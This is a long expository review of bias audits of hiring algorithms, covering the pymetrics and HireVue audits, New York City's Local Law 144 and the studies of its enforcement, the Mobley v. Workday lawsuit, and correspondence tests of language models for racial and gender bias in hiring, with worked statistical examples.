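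The company had built the four-fifths rule into its product. Its staff tested each model on a reference set of more than 10,000 past players whose sex and race they knew, with equal numbers from each group, and released the model only if it passed. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) notes that they also published their testing code, audit-AI.

In 2020 pymetrics paid researchers at Northeastern University to check whether the company did what it claimed. The university received the full payment, as a grant, before the researchers delivered their findings. The researchers could publish negative findings after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any fault, and they did not tell the company which tests they would run. Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* makes the contract and budget public.

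Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, set out five questions and what they found:

- Did the code apply the four-fifths rule as the documents described? It did.
- Did the models use sex or race as an input? They didn't.
- Could a client sneak a biased model past the check by supplying manipulated data? The auditors tried and failed.
- Could a careless or dishonest employee release a biased model? The software wouldn't have stopped one. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors thought reasonable.
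- Did the way staff cleaned the data distort the test? Some groups had more missing data than others, but filling the gaps by other methods barely changed the impact ratios.

The auditors concluded that pymetrics "passed the audit", subject to a long list of exclusions. They had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule and not to examine combined groups such as Black women. They also didn't check whether the company's games predicted job performance, which they considered beyond their expertise as computer scientists.

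Wilson and colleagues also left out the tests that pymetrics said it ran each year on models already in use. They worried that the reference set might not resemble the people who would apply for a given job. The company's promise to retest models on real applicants and replace any that failed partly reassured them, but they had not audited that process.

### Audit washing, and the auditors' defence

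Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, use "audit washing" to mean false assurance from an audit. The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021) raised the same worry about the HireVue audit, asking whether such work reduced bias or was "simply good PR". Brookings blames auditors' dependence on their clients for future contracts. It recommends that auditors have no financial relationship with the company beyond the audit, be paid before they report, and examine data, code or models directly. In the press release announcing its audit result, HireVue also said it would keep working with the auditor, ORCAA.

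ORCAA's defence is that HireVue did all of this voluntarily. Most companies never commission an independent audit, and ORCAA saw HireVue's willingness to do so and act on the findings as evidence that it cared about bias. ORCAA added that the field has few firm rules, so much of the work is finding concerns and addressing them. That is a fair description of the work, but it makes "work as advertised" an odd headline for a conversation about possible improvements.

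Wilson and colleagues defended taking the money, arguing that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them and graduate students would do hard work without pay. Their safeguards were much stronger than those at HireVue, and Brookings judged their audit far more thorough. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the published paper, although the academics alone wrote the original audit report and the paper's account of its methods and results. Even so, members of the research community that published the paper signed an open letter objecting to pymetrics marketing the work as a "third-party audit".

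I think "audit washing" describes HireVue's publicity better than it does either team of auditors. ORCAA plainly stated the limits of its audit, but HireVue left them out.

 

### What practitioners reported

In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock and colleagues tried to find out who was doing this work. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to AI auditing, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten. Only 56 of the 152 had ever taken part in an audit. Sixteen had worked as contractors, twelve had audited their own employer's systems, and eleven had worked as independent outsiders. One interviewee, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, said that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point".

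The survey found that auditors' methods had little in common. According to Ojewale and colleagues, 62% of the practitioners surveyed used existing software tools, but only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit. If those percentages refer to the 56 people with audit experience, 7% is about four people. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, and a system for evaluating and perhaps accrediting auditors. They also wanted companies to tell people when an algorithm is used to judge them.

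Ojewale and colleagues then catalogued 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, mostly in North America. Many of the tools help auditors measure a system's performance or manage standards. Far fewer help them discover what harm a system is doing, explain the results to others, or press a company to act on them. Practitioners often adapted tools or built their own, and they struggled to get good data that the audited company had not compromised. The researchers recruited interviewees largely through their own contacts, so the study is better evidence of what these problems are than of how common they are.

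### Four million real applications

The pymetrics audit kept its good reputation for several years. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presented it as an example of accountable AI "done well". *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) then analyzed how the company's software had affected real applicants.

The researchers obtained records of 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, dating from December 2018 to December 2022. The company supplied the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not veto the findings. They counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation and anything lower as a rejection.

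They tested for adverse impact in two parts. A group's impact ratio had to be below 0.8, and the gap also had to be statistically significant. For the second part they calculated a z-statistic, which measures the gap between two selection rates against the variation that chance would produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and n₁ are the selection rate and number of applicants for the most selected group, s₂ and n₂ are the same figures for the group under test, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A z of 1.96 or more counts as significant. If a tool treated the groups alike, chance would produce a gap that wide, in either direction, about 5% of the time.

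Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.76, but z is only 1.7, so the tool passes. If it selects 100 of 200 men and 76 of 200 women, the ratio is the same but z rises to 2.4, and the tool fails.

The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants across all positions combined. The ratio is 0.90, which is above 0.8, and the company's researchers had published a similar pooled result. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

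Running hundreds of tests creates a new problem, because some gaps will look significant by luck. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which raises the bar so that false alarms should make up no more than 5% of the significant results on average. The last two columns show how many positions had adverse impact against each group before and after the correction:

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Before correction | After correction |
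|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Black applicants submitted about 40,000 applications to the 82 positions, or 26% of all their applications. If the software had recommended Black applicants for those jobs at the same rate as the most selected group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications.

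The researchers also examined groups defined by both race and gender, which the Northeastern team had agreed to leave out. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The figure for Black men was 35%.

### Why the pooled figure looked fine

Consider two jobs, each with 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
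|---|---|---|---|
| Job one | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Job two | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both jobs pooled | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.0 |

The results for each job fail badly, with a z of about 4.3, while the pooled figures are equal for both groups. Someone from group B who wanted job one isn't helped by the software favouring group B for job two, which may be at a different company. For this reason, selection is judged job by job under US guidelines, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that auditors of a vendor with many clients should do the same.

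In the pymetrics data, the biases mostly didn't cancel out like this. Only four positions had adverse impact against White applicants, compared with 82 against Black applicants. It seems more likely that the many positions with small gaps diluted the ones with large gaps.

Pooling can also show a disparity where none exists within any job. Suppose a tool selects 60% of applicants from each group for one job and 20% from each group for another. If 80 people from group A apply for the first job and 20 for the second, and group B does the reverse, the tool selects 52 people from group A and 28 from group B. The pooled impact ratio is 0.54, even though the tool treats the groups identically in both jobs. A vendor with a bad pooled figure therefore has as much reason as an applicant to want separate figures for each job.

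The Northeastern audit looked at individual models, so pooling doesn't explain why it missed the problem. It checked that the company tested the models properly on the reference set before release, whereas Bommasani and colleagues measured what happened when real people applied. Both findings can be correct if the applicants for some jobs differed from the reference set, as Wilson and colleagues had worried. Neither study shows whether the company's annual retests caught the positions that failed.

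### Rejected everywhere

An applicant rejected by one employer has less chance of a different result from the next if both use the same vendor. Pymetrics kept applicants' game results for 330 days and reused them for each new application. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model, so an applicant would get an identical score from each.

On average, the software rejected 41.8% of applications. If four positions each rejected that share independently, about 3% of people who applied to all four would be rejected every time (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03). The actual figure for people who applied to four positions was 10%. The researchers made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and found more people rejected everywhere than independence would predict, whatever the number of applications. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, were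 rejected by all ten.

For contrast, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed a correspondence test in which economists had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected by every company they applied to was close to what would be expected if employers decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that a shared vendor makes rejections cluster. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the economists made the invented applicants equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would be rejected more often than others even if every employer judged them separately. Bommasani and colleagues concede that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

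The researchers also ran a simulation that no study of human recruiters could match. They asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants on 495 of its models, and obtained results for 939 people. Each would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people don't apply for every job. When the researchers limited each person to a plausible range of positions, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, whereas it would have taken ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

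### How far the results reach

The data come from one vendor that used games and end in 2022, so they can't show how résumé screeners or today's language models treat applicants. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues think they therefore underestimated the number of people affected, which is probably right for the totals. The percentages could be too high or too low if people who stated their race differed from those who didn't. The researchers also applied a US standard to worldwide data. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, and more than half gave none.

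The researchers couldn't check whether the games measured anything the jobs required, a question that would matter in court. They also didn't know what recruiters did with the recommendations, but positions averaged 2,404 applications each, so few recruiters would have read many of the rejected ones.

Testing each job separately can also miss bias in jobs with few applicants. If a tool selects 12 of 20 applicants from one group and 6 of 20 from another, the impact ratio is 0.5 but z is only 1.9, so the tool passes. Fewer than half of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test for adverse impact against Black applicants. Pooled results can miss bias in large jobs, so a careful auditor would publish both. The official guidance for New York City's compulsory bias audits appears to let a vendor merge data from many employers into one calculation.

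Outsiders could do this analysis only because pymetrics agreed to share its records. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their findings will make other vendors less willing to share theirs, and they ask legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

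## New York's compulsory bias audits

HireVue and pymetrics commissioned their audits voluntarily. In November 2021 the New York City Council made audits of some hiring software compulsory, which created the first market for audits required by law. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results. After two postponements, the city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

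### What the law requires

The law applies to software that gives candidates a score, ranking or recommendation and is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. In April 2023 the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, adopted a rule defining that phrase. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer that gives a tool's score the same weight as an interview therefore doesn't need an audit.

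The auditor must be capable of impartial judgment and must not have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The rule doesn't require a licence, training or experience.

Auditors should use records of how the tool treated real candidates. They may pool records from several employers, and an employer can rely on the pooled result if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, auditors may use test data, such as invented applications, but must explain why.

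The employer must post on the jobs section of its website the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, selection or scoring rate and impact ratio for each group. It must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones cost $500 to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

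The law sets no pass mark and doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool because of its audit result. An employer that posts an impact ratio of 0.3 has met the audit requirement, though it might still face a lawsuit under other discrimination laws. Using an unaudited tool violates the requirement even if the tool is fair.

### Two calculations

If a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each group by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Asian women. The city's rule includes a worked example with 2,571 applicants, in which the tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women. The only impact ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, at 0.789. The tool selects seven of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would raise the ratio to about 0.90.

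The rule also lets an auditor omit that ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

Other tools only score candidates, and the employer chooses the cut-off. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

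This measure can miss a large difference among the top candidates. Say a tool scores 100 men and 100 women:

| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 | 30 | 10 |
| 60 to 79 | 20 | 40 |
| Below 60 | 50 | 50 |

Half of all applicants score 60 or more, so the median lies just below 60. Fifty men and fifty women are above it, so both groups have a scoring rate of 50% and the impact ratio is 1.0, which the employer could lawfully publish. But if the employer interviews only people who score at least 80, it will see 30 men and 10 women. The impact ratio at that cut-off is 0.33, and the z-statistic is 3.5, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

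Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) warned about this in *Local Law 144*, before the city settled on its rule. They worked for Holistic AI, a firm that went on to sell these audits. Using the scores that ten models had given to about 77,000 real candidates, they compared the median method with the cut-off actually used, for both sex and ethnicity. The two methods produced different results under the four-fifths rule in four of the 20 comparisons, and in three of those the median method missed a disparity that the actual cut-off revealed.

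They proposed calculating the impact ratio at every possible cut-off and then either averaging the results or reporting how often the ratio is at least 0.8. This would catch the problem in the table. However, unless the auditor knows roughly where employers set their cut-offs, the method gives equal weight to a cut-off that rejects 5% of candidates and one that rejects 95%. An auditor who knows the employer's real cut-off can test that one instead.

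### Data, definitions and clients

Both calculations are easy once the auditor has the data. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023 for *Auditing Work* (2024), and found that getting the data was one of the hardest parts of the job.

The law puts the duty on the employer, but the vendor usually holds the records and may not want to share them. Some employers had signed non-disclosure agreements with their vendors that blocked access. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get what they needed for the audit.

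Auditors also had to decide which records to use, with little guidance from the city. The same auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some clients had never collected candidates' race or sex and concluded that their tools couldn't be biased. According to Groves and colleagues, the rules forbid auditors from inferring these traits, but auditors often inferred them from names. One client without data on sex assumed an even split because the US population is about half male, which doesn't show whom its tool had selected.

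Much of the remaining work was interpreting the law. Two employers can buy the same model and reach opposite conclusions about whether they need an audit, because the answer depends on how much weight each gives the model's score. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition of which tools need an audit. Employers also disagreed about who counted as an independent auditor. Some had another department do the audit, although the rule appears to exclude anyone who works for the employer.

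The formula for the impact ratio also caused trouble. Auditors had traditionally decided which group might need protection before looking at the data. New York's rule instead compares every group with the one that has the highest rate, and a small group can have the highest rate by luck. In the city's example of a scoring tool, two groups share the top rate, and one of them has four members.

Bad results often upset clients. One auditor compared their reactions to "the stages of grief". Clients first insisted that they must have sent the wrong data, then despaired, and finally accepted the finding.

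### Four jobs under one title

Groves and colleagues found that people in this market did four different jobs, sometimes in combination:

- **Preparation:** helping a company collect its data and get ready for an audit.
- **The audit itself:** doing the calculations and writing the report.
- **Advice:** suggesting how the company could reduce any bias.
- **Certification:** confirming that an audit followed a proper procedure.

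Two interviewees who prepared companies for audits refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor shouldn't give advice. They also said wider consulting on responsible AI paid better than helping with audits. Others saw no conflict between advising and auditing, and one said working closely with clients on their data improved the audit.

An auditor who also recommends fixes to a tool may have to judge those fixes in the next year's audit. US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. New York's rule excludes anyone who helped develop the tool, but it doesn't make clear whether advice on fixing it counts as development.

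### The search for published audits

The city keeps no central list of audits, so researchers had to look for them one website at a time. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell students to search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students searched as keen job applicants would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

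The researchers drew most of the sample from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. It also can't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might think the law doesn't cover its tool, or might have put the report where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or the law doesn't apply to it. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers wrote to them, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

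Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that employers published were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors told the Groves team that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule, and several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

Wright and colleagues suspect that employers publish audit results selectively, but can't prove it. Employers have a financial incentive to do so, because a published ratio could serve as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more than the fines for violating the law. Wright and colleagues calculate that those fines would total at most $547,500 for a full year of violations.

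### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues published a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, in 2025. They gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports because some reports cover several tools or jobs. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios in 386, but the two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. If about 2% of ratios were low and they varied independently, roughly four audits in ten would still contain a low one. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women overall.

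Auditors didn't all use the same formula for impact ratios. Under the city's definition, a ratio can't exceed 1, but 54% of the audits reported at least one above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Missing information was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several cases more applicants were unknown than known. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If the tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and x more applicants gave no answer, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in this range:

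s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower end assumes that everyone who gave no answer belonged to the group and that the tool rejected them all. The upper end assumes that the tool selected them all.

For example, a tool might select 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, while another 40 applicants don't state their sex. The published impact ratio for women would be 0.90. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, women's selection rate would be 45/140, or 32%, and the ratio would fall to 0.64. If the tool selected all 40, the ratio would be 1.21.

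By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, though Gerchick and colleagues accept that the applicants who gave no answer are unlikely to have all belonged to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the share fell to 28%. They want auditors to publish this range and to report how the tool treated applicants who gave no answer.

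Pooled data also made the audits hard to interpret, because readers often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data, if any, came from the employer that posted it. Reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some of the same results. Each employer may set its own cut-off and attract different applicants, so a shared figure may not describe any of them well. Pooling can also hide bias in particular jobs, as the later study of pymetrics data found.

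Sixteen percent of the reports used test data. One auditor generated the candidates' scores with a random-number function, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate. Neither method can show how a tool treats real people. Another audit that relied on test data came with a dashboard that marked every result green.

### Who checked the auditors

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Posing as members of the public, the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of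 the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data, and how employers had posted the results. The department had chosen the 32 from lists of companies that had already published audits, so its review couldn't identify employers that had published none.

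The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account matches DLA Piper's.

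### The case for the law

One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the law was "the first pancake", which always comes out badly but makes the next ones better. That is a reasonable defence. When HireVue bought its audit in 2020, no rules specified what the auditor had to calculate or publish. Three years later, the city had set a formula and a list of groups, and employers were publishing the results, many of them unflattering.

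Gerchick and colleagues could find the faults in 116 audits only because employers had to publish them. The Comptroller could check the department's work because both could compare the same published audits with a written rule.

The law may also have changed what some employers do. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. Auditors reported that clients had begun to document their systems and discuss them internally, in some cases for the first time. But there is no good evidence that the law has reduced discrimination. Nobody knows which employers use the tools, and an employer that drops one may replace it with recruiters whose biases nobody measures.

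### The market in late 2026

The law has produced a small market, judging by the published audits. Gerchick and colleagues found 44 reports by 11 auditors over about 16 months, and Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI wrote more than half of them. This count excludes any audits that employers paid for but kept private.

Stricter enforcement could bring auditors more clients. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, told companies to expect more aggressive and sophisticated enforcement by the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. The department now has more money and staff, which weakens its stated reason for relying on complaints, a shortage of resources.

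In September the New York City Public Advocate called for more regulation of AI in *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), which described Local Law 144 as the first of its kind in the country. The City Council held a hearing on ten AI bills in October. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the package combined fines with private lawsuits and payments to whistleblowers. Local Law 144, by contrast, gives candidates no right to sue over a missing audit.

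Software now does some of the auditor's work. Eticas.ai, an auditing firm, sells a program that performs the calculations the law requires. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who both work for the company, put its price at "a fraction of the cost" of a manual audit in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They give no figures, but the claim is plausible because the calculations mostly involve counting people and dividing.

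Even with software, auditors still have to trust the client's data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect that the applicants in some published audits weren't from New York, based on the demographic mix. They recommend using only data from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city. They also want regulators to rerun a small random sample of audited tools with the developers and auditors, to check that the data came from the real system.

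An employer probably can't satisfy the law just by running such a program, because the city defines an independent auditor as a person or group capable of impartial judgment. But an auditor who offers little beyond the calculation will struggle to charge much. It is harder to automate the tasks that Groves and colleagues' interviewees found difficult, such as getting records from a reluctant vendor and deciding whether the law applies.

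### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit could give companies a reason to commission audits even without pressure from New York's inspectors. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued Workday, a large supplier of human-resources software. He had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software, and alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. According to *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), the judge has ruled that federal discrimination law can treat Workday as an employer, because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do. In June 2026 the judge was still considering whether Workday could also be liable under California law.

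The ruling most directly affects vendors, who can no longer assume that only their clients will face claims. It doesn't establish that Workday discriminated or require anyone to commission an audit. Employers remain exposed too, and would be unwise to assume that a suit against their vendor protects them. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study of pymetrics data, told Dunham that the legal exposure "sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor", which goes too far given the Workday ruling.

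An employer worried about a suit like Mobley's would need a different audit from the one New York requires. The city's calculation allows pooled data and doesn't cover age or disability, two of Mobley's three grounds. A useful audit would include age and test each large job separately, at the cut-off the employer uses.

Even a thorough audit wouldn't cover every legal risk. Another case, Kistler v. Eightfold AI, concerns whether scoring a candidate creates duties under the US law on consumer reports (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). Comparing selection rates wouldn't help to answer that question.

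The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage employers from commissioning audits, because a bad result might help the plaintiff. DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of their existing audits, which could keep the findings confidential. Mobley v. Workday therefore gives employers a reason to hire auditors, but probably for work whose results job seekers will never see.

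## Testing language models for bias

New York's formula suits software that does one task, such as scoring applicants. But a recruiter can paste a résumé into a general-purpose language model like ChatGPT and ask for a score, a salary estimate or a note to the hiring manager. The model may be fair at one of these tasks and biased at another, so an auditor has to decide which to test.

Older screening software usually learned from people's past ratings of applicants, and an auditor could look for bias in those ratings. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) point out that a language model can rate applicants without any past ratings to learn from. It may also answer in prose, and the answer can change if the user rewords the question or asks it again.

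Language models are easier to audit than employers in one respect, because researchers can get responses from them to tens of thousands of invented applications. Researchers have therefore mostly relied on correspondence tests, a written method that developed from paired testing.

### Building a correspondence test

Gaebler and colleagues tested eight models available in April 2024. Those models are long out of date, but the study is still a good guide to the procedure.

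1. **Choose a task.** The researchers used a public-records request to get applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 applicants who had supplied a résumé and recorded a video interview. Each model had to summarise the candidate and give a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.
2. **Build matched inputs.** They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. They removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband, and assigned each version one of three similar Texas universities at random.
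3. **Vary only the group signal.** Otherwise the versions differed only in name, title and pronouns. The researchers also asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex, and in most cases over 90% of the answers matched the intended identity.
4. **Repeat across prompts.** They reworded the instructions four times by having a model translate them into another language and back. They also tried leaving out the interview, moving the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia, and telling the model to follow federal discrimination guidance.
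5. **Score the outputs.** They analysed the numerical recommendation and ignored the prose.
6. **Test the difference.** They compared the groups' average scores, allowing for the fact that all eight versions of an application share the same qualifications.
7. **Correct for multiple comparisons.** Comparing women with men, and three racial groups with White applicants, on eight models makes 32 comparisons. An auditor can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, as in the study of pymetrics applications, or the stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests.

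The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than White ones. The pattern held when the researchers changed the prompt, though they tested those changes only on GPT-3.5.

Removing names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real applications barely changed the impact ratios, and a simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex from what was left. A tool that discriminates through other clues can therefore pass a test that changes only names.

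Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that names suggest a person's education, income and citizenship as well as race. If a model marks down résumés with distinctively Black names, it may be reacting partly to social class. The applicant loses the interview either way, but the auditor cannot conclude that race alone was the cause. Using many names helps, since a handful may carry associations of their own. Gaebler and colleagues used 20 full names per group, and Keita and colleagues used at least 670.

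It also helps to check which background the model infers from the names. When Keita and colleagues added clues such as memberships and languages, four models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time. They recognised the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that the background was unclear. A gap between the "Black" and "White" versions in that study may therefore be a gap between applicants with a recognisable background and applicants without one.

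When auditors have a language model write the test résumés, the model may change how qualified a candidate sounds along with the name. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) describe a system of this kind built by staff at the recruitment company ManpowerGroup. The system writes neutral résumés before adding any sign of identity, and they advise scoring the résumés with a model from a different family.

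### A worked example with 1,000 pairs

Suppose an auditor gives a model 1,000 pairs of résumés and asks whether to interview each candidate. The résumés in each pair are identical except that one has a man's name and the other has a woman's.

| | B selected | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **A selected** | 500 | 70 |
| **A rejected** | 40 | 390 |

In 890 pairs the model gave both versions the same answer, so those pairs can't show which version it prefers. McNemar's test uses only the other 110. If the model had no overall preference, each version should win about 55 of them. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

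(70 − 40)² / (70 + 40) = 900 / 110 ≈ 8.2

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and a model with no preference would produce 8.2 or more only about 0.4% of the time. (Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 7.6 here.)

Yet the model selected 570 men and 540 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.540 / 0.570, or about 0.95, far above the four-fifths threshold. The bias the test detected is probably real, but it is small. The gap is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 5. For an employer with 10,000 female applicants, a 3-point gap would mean 300 fewer interviews.

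Pairing the résumés removes the differences in quality between candidates that would otherwise hide a small bias. If the auditor had treated them as two unrelated groups of 1,000 and used the z-statistic from the study of pymetrics applications, z would be only 1.35, and the gap would look like chance.

The number of tests also matters. If this were one of 14 models tested, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.36%, and a result of 0.4% would just miss it. A reader who sees only the one striking result can't tell how many models were tested.

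### What to report

An auditor should publish all four counts, the confidence interval, the exact model version and settings, the prompts, the names, the number of comparisons, and how many answers were unusable because the model refused or rambled.

Researchers often don't report how much their fairness results might vary. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reviewed 28 sets of published results on fairness in hiring software and found that 21 gave only single figures, with no interval or other measure of uncertainty.

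According to the same paper, auditors should separate how large a disparity is from how often it occurs. It gives the example of Wilson and Caliskan's tests of models that rank résumés. When one model screened accountants, White names had an average advantage of about 10% in the top tenth of candidates. The average alone doesn't show that White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%.

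An auditor should also measure how much the results vary when nothing relevant has changed. Yashwant and colleagues tried nine measures on 100 invented candidates and five jobs. Most showed no problem, but two, the stability of candidates' ranks and the quality of the ranking, gave borderline warnings. One warning concerned the neutral résumés, which carried no sign of any group. That looks more like noise than bias. Their report shows each result against a strict threshold for researchers and a looser one for executives and lawyers. It labels both clearly, but a company could be tempted to pass on only the results for the looser one.

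### Which group do the models favour?

Studies since 2025 disagree about the direction of bias. In the largest recent comparison, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to give applicants a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs that differed only in having a distinctively White or Black name. Four of the results show the range:

| Model | Released | Only White name advanced | Only Black name advanced | Gap in favour of White names |
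|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 points |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 points |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model to favour White names significantly. Nine models favoured Black names, and seven of those gaps remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. Four models showed no clear gap. On sex, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 other models tested favoured women. The gaps were mostly small. Only one of the 27 comparisons would fail the four-fifths rule, with Claude 3 Haiku advancing men at about 0.79 times the rate of women.

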